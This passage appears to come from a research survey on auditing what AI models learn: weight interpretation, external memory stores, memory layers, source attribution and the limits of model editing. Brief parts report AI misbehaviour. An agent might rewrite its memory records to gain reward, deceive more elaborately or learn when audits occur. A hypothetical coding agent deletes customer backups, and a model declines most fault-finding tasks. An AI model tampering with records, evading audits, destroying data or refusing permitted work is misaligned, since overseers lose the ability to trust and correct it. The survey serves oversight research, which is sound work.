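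Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effects of seeing the weights and being able to calculate, which the earlier demonstrations had mixed. Their networks predicted deaths among simulated patients, and most contained one planted relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value passes a threshold. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculator returned only the network's predictions and hid the weights.

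The same was true when Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Given a calculator, Astra found the affected group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. A simple search program also found the group in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. With a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a fault, often arguing that they had no definite answer. With a longer instruction that told it to make a reasonable choice and continue, it declined none.

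These results suggest that an auditor of a small network should ask to run it before asking for its weights. They apply less well to language models. A network with 20 numerical inputs is easy to test thoroughly, but a language model accepts any text and may behave differently only after a particular code. In Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic test, where the auditor lacked the code, questioning scored 1.38 and the adapter scored 4.76. Internal access helped because ordinary questions did not bring out the behaviour.

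### Correct answers from prior knowledge

A reader can also name a network's training data correctly without having understood its weights. Kundu asked Claude which language each of three small transformers had learned. They had trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, but Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers are not evidence that it understood the weights. In another test, he padded the inputs and outputs of networks that played simple control games so that they all had the same shape. The first version of the padding happened to match the shape of LunarLander, a well-known game, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

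Some of the successes also relied on what Claude already knew. Claude recognised the Atari game Pong by identifying which bytes of the console's memory the network relied on most, and then remembering what Pong stores there. The first step does read the weights, but the second would not work for a private system that nobody has written about.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested the problem with image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified one network's training data as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 90 per cent confidence. It gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food and, with 45 per cent confidence, for a CIFAR-10 network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled. When Ahmed reordered the ten classes, Claude still found the division in the weights between the four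 vehicle classes and the six animal classes. But it labelled the classes according to their usual order, so all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

The DIT results are less open to this objection. The test used the same question for 100 different topics, and the fine-tuned model had the same chance to guess when asked directly. A reader could not infer from general knowledge of how people fine-tune models that this particular change concerns basketball. Ahmed's findings are also consistent with real reading, since Claude got the groups right even when it got their names wrong.

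In an audit of the coding agent, the expected answer would be much easier to guess. A reader who knows that a backup has vanished may say that the model learned to delete files when space runs short, just because that is plausible. To test for this, the auditor could ask the same reader the same question about a different weight change, from sessions in which the agent never deleted anything. If the reader gives the same answer, that answer did not come from the weights.

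## The view that experience should be kept in a store built for lookup

Nobody designed a language model's weights to be searched, so an auditor of the weights depends on edits, cues or specially trained readers. Some researchers would rather record experience separately as it happens. An auditor of the coding agent could then look up the missing backup much as in a database. Some designs keep readable text outside the model. Others build large lookup tables into the network or train the model to name the documents it learned from, and these give an auditor less readable text.

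### DeChant's four principles

DeChant expects developers to give agents episodic memories because remembering past events helps with planning and solving problems. He doubts that they could simply give an agent its whole history as input, since reprocessing it at every step would be wasteful and decades of records would not fit. Agents will therefore need a more compact store, and he proposes four principles for it:

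1. People should be able to interpret the memories, because they need an accurate account of an agent's actions to monitor or explain them. Text and video are directly readable. Compressed memories need a reliable way to produce summaries and answer questions, such as whether the agent has ever done something before.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories. They may want to protect their privacy or stop the agent from repeating a bad episode, and they could add an episode as an example or a warning.
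3. Users should be able to detach the memories from the rest of the system. Otherwise, deleting them would be as difficult as unlearning, which does not yet work reliably.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their memories. If an agent's reward depends on its own report of what it did, it might earn more by changing the record than by changing its behaviour.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users edit memories and preventing agents from doing so. This is a practical problem for coding agents, which often run with their user's permissions and can change any file the user can. Complete user control also conflicts with auditing, because a user could delete the evidence of what an agent did on their instructions. An auditor would want a second copy that neither the user nor the agent can alter.

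A separate store also gives overseers some control over what the agent knows. An agent with internet access can look up almost anything about the world, but its own history isn't online, so overseers who control the store can withhold that history.

DeChant concedes that episodic memory brings its own risks. An agent that remembers what it has done and what it has told people can keep up a more elaborate deception. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, was deceptive about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. An agent might also learn when safety audits happen and what they test. Someone could use a household robot's memories to spy on the people who live there.

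A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories. In DeChant's example, a robot watches its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour, and later enters the neighbour's flat to get some because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. DeChant accepts that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems and that some readers may find them speculative.

### Frozen weights with an external store

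DeChant thinks the most straightforward design would resemble retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a store in *Learning on the Job*, using models whose weights never changed. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the system they tested.

Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with four attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if it left the bank's database in the correct state. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, but only some had a memory, which started empty.

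After each conversation, an agent with a memory received feedback and wrote a lesson. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Each lesson had a title, a rule of the form "WHEN this situation arises THEN do this", and a question that a future agent might search for. A program rejected rules that left out critical details of the correct solution. The system also ignored lessons written during a conversation, so an agent couldn't store a confident mistake before the outcome was known.

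| Model | Memory | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from outcomes | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Store built by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Store built by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

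With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while its results without a memory stayed flat. Each model also improved by reading lessons from the store the other had written. This result matters most for auditing because it shows that the useful experience was in the text, not in any hidden state of the model that wrote it.

Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, with feedback that was always accurate, and the agents met the same tasks repeatedly. The results therefore provide little evidence about new kinds of task. A stored lesson also didn't guarantee success. When Mistral Large with corrections solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65 per cent of the time.

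An auditor can list every lesson in such a store and delete any of them. They can also run the same tasks with and without a lesson to check what it does. The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference beyond chance comes from the lesson. In this system the agent also has to search for each lesson it uses, so an auditor could tell from a log of its searches which ones it saw. If the coding agent had such a memory, its habit might appear in plain words, such as "WHEN disk space runs short THEN delete old backups."

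The same store would be a poor record of what happened to the backup. The agent's instructions are to write general rules and leave out customers' names and account numbers. Automatic processes also merge duplicate lessons, remove old ones and derive new ones that no agent wrote. The agent writes its own lessons and can extend existing ones, which goes against DeChant's principle that agents should not edit their memories. An auditor would still need a separate log of the agent's actions.

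### An index modelled on the hippocampus

A log of thousands of sessions is useful only if an auditor can find the right entries. Ordinary RAG compares each passage with the question separately, so it can miss an answer that depends on combining two passages. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an index inspired by the theory that the hippocampus stores pointers to memories held elsewhere in the brain.

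To build the index, a language model reads each passage and extracts short statements that link two things, such as a person and an employer. The things become nodes in a graph and the statements become links between them. The software also links nodes with very similar names and counts how often each node appears in each passage. To answer a question, the model picks out the names in it, and the software finds the closest nodes. It then spreads probability through the graph from those nodes:

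p = ½s + ½Mp

In this formula, s is the distribution that gives equal probability to each of the question's nodes, M moves probability along the links, and p is the final distribution. A passage's score is the sum of its nodes' probabilities in p, with a node counted each time it appears in the passage. The full method also gives more weight to names that appear in few passages.

Suppose an auditor asks whether the agent has wiped anything belonging to a customer called Acme, and each of four records produces one link. The question's nodes are "Acme" and "agent". Each ends up with a probability of 1/3, disk 7 with 1/6, and disks 2 and 9 with 1/12 each.

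| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| Acme's backup is on disk 7 | 0.50 |
| The agent wiped disk 7 | 0.50 |
| Acme's invoices are on disk 2 | 0.42 |
| The agent wiped disk 9 | 0.42 |

The two records that together answer the question come first, although neither mentions both Acme and the agent. A search that scored each record separately would have no basis for ranking disk 7 above disk 9.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured what share of the passages needed to answer a question appeared in the top five results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several passages, HippoRAG found 89.1 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the search method it was built on. The gain was smaller on the harder MuSiQue set, from 49.2 to 51.9 per cent, and on HotpotQA HippoRAG did slightly worse than the search method.

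On MuSiQue, nearly half the relevant passages were missing from the top five results, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a record doesn't exist. But the passages remain in the store, so an auditor can read them all or search another way. The auditor can also list every node in the index and the passages it points to. To delete an episode, they would need to remove both its text and the links extracted from it.

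Events may also be related only because they happened at about the same time. Dury (2026), in *Predictive Associative Memory*, tested this on synthetic data. When the related events did not resemble each other, similarity search found none of them in its top 20 results, while a network trained on which events had occurred together found 42 per cent. In a log with reliable timestamps, an auditor can get much of this benefit by reading the entries just before and after the deletion.

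### Memory layers

The stores described so far hold text that the model reads as part of its input. A memory layer puts the lookup inside the network, where each entry, or slot, has a key and a value that training adjusts. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of a transformer's feed-forward layers with lookups into a shared pool of slots. The layer first computes a query q from the current token's vector. If the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values, the lookup is

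I = the positions of the k largest entries of Kq

s = softmax(K_I q)

y = sV_I

where softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. This works like attention, except that the keys and values are weights that last from one text to the next, and only the k best matches count. The lookup is therefore far more selective than an ordinary feed-forward layer, and might use 32 slots out of a million.

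Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut that splits the query in half and compares each half with its own list of half-keys. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,048,576 combinations, one for each slot, and a slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores. Suppose the best scores in the first list are 0.9 and 0.2, and the best in the second are 0.8 and 0.3. The two best slots score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Softmax gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the output is 0.62 times the first slot's value plus 0.38 times the second's.

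Memory layers help most with facts. When Berges and colleagues added 64 million memory slots to a model with 1.3 billion weights, its accuracy on the factual questions in Natural Questions rose from 7.8 to 20.8 per cent. But replacing more than about three feed-forward layers with memory layers made the model worse, so memory layers cannot do everything that feed-forward layers do.

### Updating a few slots at a time

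If each fact uses only a few slots, a developer might be able to add new facts without damaging old ones. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 1.3-billion-weight model with a million slots. They taught it 1,000 facts one after another, filling each training batch with different wordings of a single fact.

Updating every slot that a batch used still caused the model to forget, because some of those slots also served general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot by how specific it was to the batch:

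score = (share of the batch's lookups that use the slot) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1 per cent of the new batch's lookups and appears in nine of the web batches scores 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. A slot that accounts for 5 per cent of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 web batches scores zero. Training then changed the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and no other weights in the model.

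With Lin and colleagues' method, learning the new facts lowered the model's score on Natural Questions, a test of what it already knew, by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 71 per cent for LoRA. The methods used different optimisers, but Lin and colleagues report that theirs also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and also found much less forgetting than with full fine-tuning.

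Lin and colleagues also looked for the slots that belong to a fact, which they defined as those used by every wording of the fact and by the question about it. A fact typically had between 100 and 500 such slots. The fact that the cat in the TV series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna had 169, and updating 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. A fact in a memory layer therefore has something like an address, though it is spread over many slots.

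With such a system, a developer could keep an unusually precise record of updates by saving the list of slots each batch changed, along with their old values. An auditor could then see which numbers a batch had altered, and compare the model before and after to verify that nothing else had changed. Because the values are vectors, the auditor could not read the stored fact from them and would have to question the model or consult the saved batch.

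Deletion works cleanly only for the latest update. If each of the 1,000 facts had changed 500 slots chosen at random, about 39 per cent of any one fact's slots would also have changed for at least one other fact. Related facts probably overlap more. Restoring the old values for an early fact could therefore damage later facts, and later training may have compensated for the values being removed.

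### Engram

In a memory layer, the query depends on everything the network has computed so far, so an auditor must run the model to find out which slots a sentence uses. Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, works out the address from the words alone. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works:

1. At each position in the text, Engram takes the last few tokens and removes differences such as capital letters, so that "Space Needle" and "space needle" count as the same phrase.
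2. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns its input into a number, converts the phrase into a row number in a table. Engram repeats this with several formulas and tables.
3. It joins the vectors in those rows into a single vector e.
4. A gate compares e with the model's current state h and decides how much of the retrieved material to use.

The gate is

α = σ(norm(h)·norm(W_K e)/√d)

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of dimensions, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In the basic version, Engram then adds αW_V e to the model's state, along with a further term computed from neighbouring positions. W_K and W_V are trained matrices. If the retrieved material doesn't fit the context, α should be close to zero.

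The gate is necessary because different phrases can share a row. The vocabulary that Cheng and colleagues used allows nearly 10 billion possible pairs of tokens, far more than the rows in any table. Using several formulas helps, since two phrases that share a row in one table are unlikely to share one in the others. *Let the Gate Decide* reports that the gate tends to open for names and fixed phrases.

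Engram is already in use. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines it in two models, including DeepSeek's own V4.1-Flash. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes that model as having two Engram modules with 196 billion weights in total. At every position in a text, each module looks up the last two, three and four tokens, using eight tables for each length, and so retrieves 24 rows. Each table has about 16 million rows.

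An auditor with the tables could calculate which rows a customer's name maps to without running the model. A two-token name maps to eight rows in each module. But every three-token or four-token phrase that contains the name maps to other rows, so a complete list would require every such phrase in the training data. Erasing the rows would also affect any other phrases that share them. The auditor would still have to test the whole model to verify an erasure, because the ordinary layers may hold the same information. Like other weights, the tables cannot replace a log of the agent's actions.

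### Training a model to name its sources

Another approach leaves knowledge in the ordinary weights but trains the model to cite the document that knowledge came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into every training document and continued training an existing model on these documents. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give the identifier of a supporting document. They used only some of the documents for fine-tuning and tested the model on the others.

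They made 100,000 documents from facts about invented people. One document covered people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston, and its identifier was "bro-goo-aus-joh". When asked where Lora Johnston worked, the model had to name her employer and give that identifier. The question contains only one of the identifier's four parts, and many people share a surname, so the model could not derive the identifier from the question.

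Khalifa and colleagues report reasonable success on documents left out of the fine-tuning, with little harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The results depended heavily on the details of training. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and when the model could attend across document boundaries, it associated identifiers with facts from neighbouring documents. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document did not generalise to new questions unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. The training data also had to present each document's sentences in several orders.

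An auditor can check such a citation by opening the document and looking for the claim. This shows whether the document supports the answer, but not whether the model learned the answer there. In this experiment, a document that supports the answer must also be the one the model learned it from, because each fact appears in exactly one document. On the web, a fact may appear in thousands. The auditor can list the documents from the developer's records, but not what the model learned from each one. Deleting a document from those records leaves the weights unchanged, so the model could still cite it.

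Each of the coding agent's training sessions could have its own identifier, and the auditor could ask which session taught it to delete backups. This would be a much harder test than the experiment, which concerned single facts that each had one source. A habit may come from many sessions, and an ordinary session number would have no connection with the session's content.

### What the rest of the network learns

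The main objection to all these designs is that a store shows only what was written in it, not what the rest of the network learned from the same experience. If the rest of the network learned from it too, deleting the entry doesn't undo that learning.

Tablan and colleagues have a good reply for agents with frozen weights, because only the store carried anything from one attempt to the next in their experiment. The reply fails as soon as someone trains the model on the agent's sessions. If the company gave its coding agent a store but continued the monthly fine-tuning, an auditor could remove the lesson about old backups from the store and find that the agent still deleted them.

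Sparse memory fine-tuning offers a similar guarantee for later updates, which change only the selected slots, but not for the original training, when the slots and the other layers learn together. Cheng and colleagues compared a model with Engram's table to one of the same size without it. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the table relieving the early layers of routine work, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning. The other layers had therefore learned to work differently because of the table, and listing its rows would not reveal that.

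Even with frozen weights, the text in the store doesn't fully determine what the agent does. The robot in DeChant's example could remember the borrowed sugar accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues object that RAG cannot guarantee that a model relied on the text it retrieved. An auditor can test whether the model relied on an entry by removing or changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, which is easier with a store than with ordinary weights.

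Lin and colleagues also suggest that some experience may be unsuitable for lookup. They want agents to become better programmers with practice, and doubt that retrieving past episodes would be enough, because it is hard to know which episode is relevant to a new problem. The bank experiment is partial evidence against this doubt, since written rules did improve performance on tasks with many steps. But those tasks recurred, and Mistral Large still failed more than 80 per cent of its attempts after learning from corrections. DeChant accepts that memories users can detach may be less useful to an agent than memories spread through the whole system, as they are in the brain. He hopes researchers will find designs that are both safe and effective, but does not say how much less useful those designs would be.

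## Does finding where a fact is stored tell us what an edit will do?

With a readable store, an auditor can find an entry, delete it and check what changes. In ordinary weights, researchers have successfully changed facts by editing layers where they had found little sign of those facts. This casts doubt on the locality assumption, which is that editing the part of the weights that holds a fact will change that fact and little else. Part of the confusion comes from using "localized" for several different findings.

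### Readable, active and editable

Someone who claims that a fact belongs to one part of a model may mean that the part is:

- readable, so that they can recover the fact from its activations;
- causally active, so that disturbing it changes the model's answer;
- editable, so that changing its weights produces a new answer and leaves other answers mostly alone.

A simplified example shows how we can find where a fact is stored without learning what an edit will do. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later layers receive. Suppose we ask a transformer whether Gazi University is in Ankara or Glasgow, and it answers "Ankara" if the final total is negative and "Glasgow" if it is positive. For this question, layer 5 adds −3 and every other layer adds zero.

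| Layer | Answer readable in the total after this layer | Removing the layer's output changes the result | An edit here can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Yes | No | Yes |

An engineer could make layer 9 add +6 for this university, which raises the total to +3 and changes the answer to "Glasgow". The edit works even though layer 9 contributed nothing to the original answer.

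Real models show similar mismatches. Suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons in BERT made the right answer less likely, so those neurons causally affect the answer. But editing such neurons in GPT-2 XL worked barely better than making no edit.

### Tracing and edit success

Causal tracing adds noise to a subject's name and then restores parts of the original computation, which gives each fact its own profile across the layers. If these profiles showed where to edit, edits should work best where a fact's profile peaks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that the model knew, traced each one, and used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model.

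They compared two scores for each fact and layer:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The tracing effect is the share of the true answer's lost probability that comes back when the experimenters restore the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. The rewrite score is how much an edit raises the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

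At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues could predict 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores from the edited layer alone, and 1.6 per cent from the tracing effect alone. Using both raised the share to 94.8 per cent, 0.1 points more than the layer alone.

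These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, and there was little left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also ran harder tests, including erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give it despite noise in the subject's name. They used four editing methods, two of them forms of fine-tuning. In these tests the choice of layer predicted 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to predict, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or scores for rewordings and neighbouring facts.

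Hase and colleagues defend tracing on the grounds that it shows where information about a fact is present while the model computes its answer, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change that answer. An edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, since each layer depends on the right input from earlier ones, and they leave it as a hypothesis.

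The defence is reasonable, and the simplified model above behaves this way. But it weakens the case that facts are stored at specific locations in the weights, because that case relied on successful edits to link tracing results to particular weights. If edits succeed almost as well where tracing finds little, a successful edit does not confirm that training put the fact there. This also matters for deletion, because an edit can suppress an answer by outweighing it, without removing the original information.

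### What the choice of layer depends on

Some layers are still better to edit than others, and engineers can find them without tracing individual facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a refined version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared choosing the best layer for each fact with using the single layer that worked best on average. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on CounterFact was 98.7 per cent with the single layer and 100 per cent with the best layer for each fact.

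The gap was larger on WikiBio, another editing benchmark. In Gemma3-12B, editing at the best layer for each fact scored 93.0 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent at the best single layer and 68.2 per cent at layers chosen by tracing. This comparison favours the single layer, because Datta and colleagues chose it using the same test facts and the same score. However, they report that layers chosen on a separate dataset also worked well on new facts. Which layer is good to edit therefore seems to depend mainly on the model, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could predict so much from the layer alone.

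Average tracing results may help identify such layers in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, ranking groups of layers by tracing effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by editing success, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where tracing effects had faded. An engineer would have had to try the edits to know which case applied.

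### When the location depends on the question

A fact should keep its address when someone asks about it in different words. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked whether its knowledge neurons do. They used GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and found the neurons for several wordings of each fact. They then calculated a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

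Suppose three wordings lead to the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {c, d} and {e, f}. Of the six neurons, only c appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Chen and colleagues classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed cut-off. Under all three of their methods for finding neurons, 42 per cent of the facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7B and 77 per cent in LLaMA3-8B. Choosing the cut-off automatically changed these shares to 53, 70 and 70 per cent, so it's unclear whether inconsistency keeps growing with newer models. With the fixed cut-off, even the facts classed as consistent had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.25, which means most of their neurons appeared for just one wording.

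The methods may share the same errors, since all three are versions of integrated gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried to erase facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. In LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons for one wording of a fact scored 0.30 on other wordings if the fact was consistent, but only 0.04 if it was inconsistent. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated answers intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity on ordinary text roughly doubled.

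Chen and colleagues propose that these neurons belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they weakened the strongest attention connections for a query, the activity of that query's neurons fell much more than that of neurons for other wordings. Their proposal also led to a better way of choosing neurons, which favours those important for all wordings and penalises those whose importance varies. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, this method scored 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 on unrelated answers. Some neurons are therefore shared widely enough to be useful, even if the usual method overlooks them.

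Editing whole layers is less sensitive to wording, since a ROME edit usually still works when the prompt is reworded. But tracing can still point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but an engineer who used just one of the prompts would have got a misleadingly precise result. Further training can also move the tracing peak, which *Moir* (2026) found at layer 8 in the base version of Qwen3 and layer 14 in the version trained to follow instructions.

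Different forms of a rule may be stored in different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas and verbal descriptions of rules mainly to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and particular instances of those rules to layers 13 to 15. The paper therefore proposes splitting an edit between the two regions. The coding agent's habit is more like a rule than like a fact about a university. If the habit is stored similarly, changing how the agent states its policy on backups might not change what it does when a disk fills up.

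### Implied facts that fail to change

Changing one fact often requires changing others. Suppose the coding agent has learned that a customer, Acme, keeps its backups on disk 7, and an engineer edits this fact to disk 9. The answers to "What is on disk 7?" and "Which customers would lose data if disk 9 failed?" should change too. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. On MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts in sequence, some edited models give the new answer correctly but get its consequences wrong.

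ROME's formula helps to explain this failure because it is designed to leave the output for other keys almost unchanged. "Disk 7" has its own key, which is likely to differ from Acme's, and the formula treats a fact that follows logically from the edit the same as an unrelated one. It therefore tends to preserve facts about other subjects even when they should change. Consequences that the model works out from the edited subject are more likely to change. For example, after an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model gave the island new surroundings.

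When one fact is edited, it is not always clear which others should change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing Michael Jordan with Reggie Miller as the winner of a 1998 basketball award. The edit could imply that Miller played for Jordan's team or that the team never reached the final, and knowing where the original fact was stored cannot settle which. A test of ripple effects therefore has to specify the intended consequences in advance, which is easier for disk contents than for basketball history.

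### Damage from many edits

Most tests of editing are easier than ordinary use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found two practices that inflate the results most. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of an answer before checking each new one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with "Albert" can still get credit for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides later mistakes. One edited model, asked about the end of April Fools' Day, began with the target answer, "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

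Yang and colleagues instead let edited models write until they stopped naturally, gave them task instructions, and had another language model judge the full answer. The table shows the share of successful edits for Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had previously got wrong. The last column shows the share after 1,000 edits made one after another.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
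|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE, a separate memory for edits | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE, another separate memory | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

With a single edit, ROME and MEMIT still corrected more than half of the errors, so the method works to some extent under ordinary conditions. But fine-tuning did slightly better than either. After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning also kept more than half of the new answers, but the model scored only 7.2 per cent on preserving unrelated ones. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but learned almost nothing. A single score for success would hide both the damage from fine-tuning and GRACE's failure to learn.

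MEMIT did best when Yang and colleagues inserted all the facts in one batch, but no method they tested in batches reached 30 per cent after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. In a smaller test, they used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches and repeatedly checked the earlier ones. The first batch worked well initially, then deteriorated as they added more, and the later batches also became less successful. An engineer who knows where each fact is stored therefore also needs to know which edits the model has already had, and in what order.

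### Distorted relationships between facts

Damage may also spread because a model represents related things in an organised pattern. In large language models, for example, the vectors for the twelve months can form a ring in calendar order. Nishi and colleagues built an artificial task to find out what an edit does to such a pattern.

Researchers arranged 2,048 invented entities around three rings, in a different random order on each. Every entity had eight relations on each ring, to the entities one, two, three and four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random routes through these relations. It recalled between 94 and 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the ring. It also did well on facts it had never seen directly, such as the result of combining two relations. Its internal representations also formed rings.

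The experimenters then used ROME to give the model false facts. The distance of an edit is the number of steps between the old answer and the new one on the ring. To measure distortion, they calculated the distances between all the entities' vectors before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁), and compared them:

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

The vertical bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the pattern stays the same, R is 0, and if every distance doubles, R is 1. These are the average results for relations that the editing method was supposed to protect:

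| Distance of the edit | Change in recall | Change when combining two relations | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points | −5.3 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | −71.2 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 points | −78.7 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | −78.9 points | 27.3 |

R would also rise if the ring grew without changing shape, so a rise alone does not prove that the pattern broke. But two-dimensional plots of the representations showed the rings breaking up, which Nishi and colleagues called representation shattering. It happened even when they corrected facts the model had learned wrongly, and these corrections reduced recall by about 22 points on average.

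The side effects depended strongly on how far the new answer was from the old one in the model's internal arrangement, which no map of storage locations would show. To predict the damage, an engineer would therefore need to know how the model relates the two answers, as well as where to make the change.

The damage is probably smaller in large models. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits to models with 7 or 8 billion weights, whereas a two-layer transformer trained only on ring facts has much less room to absorb a change. Nishi and colleagues also made 36 edits to Llama 3 8B that introduced false facts about months, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the edited answers went from one to three months off, the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell and its ring of months became more distorted. This supports the pattern found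 in the artificial task, although the edits concerned a single, unusually regular subject.

### Protecting other knowledge

*AlphaEdit (2024)* tries to prevent such damage by restricting an edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use. It collects a set of keys to protect, K₀, and finds the directions at right angles to all of them, which are called the null space. A matrix P removes everything else from the edit. For every protected key k, Pk = 0, so the edited layer gives

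(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk.

The protected outputs stay exactly the same, however large the change Δ is. The method chooses Δ to produce the new answers while limiting interference with earlier edits.

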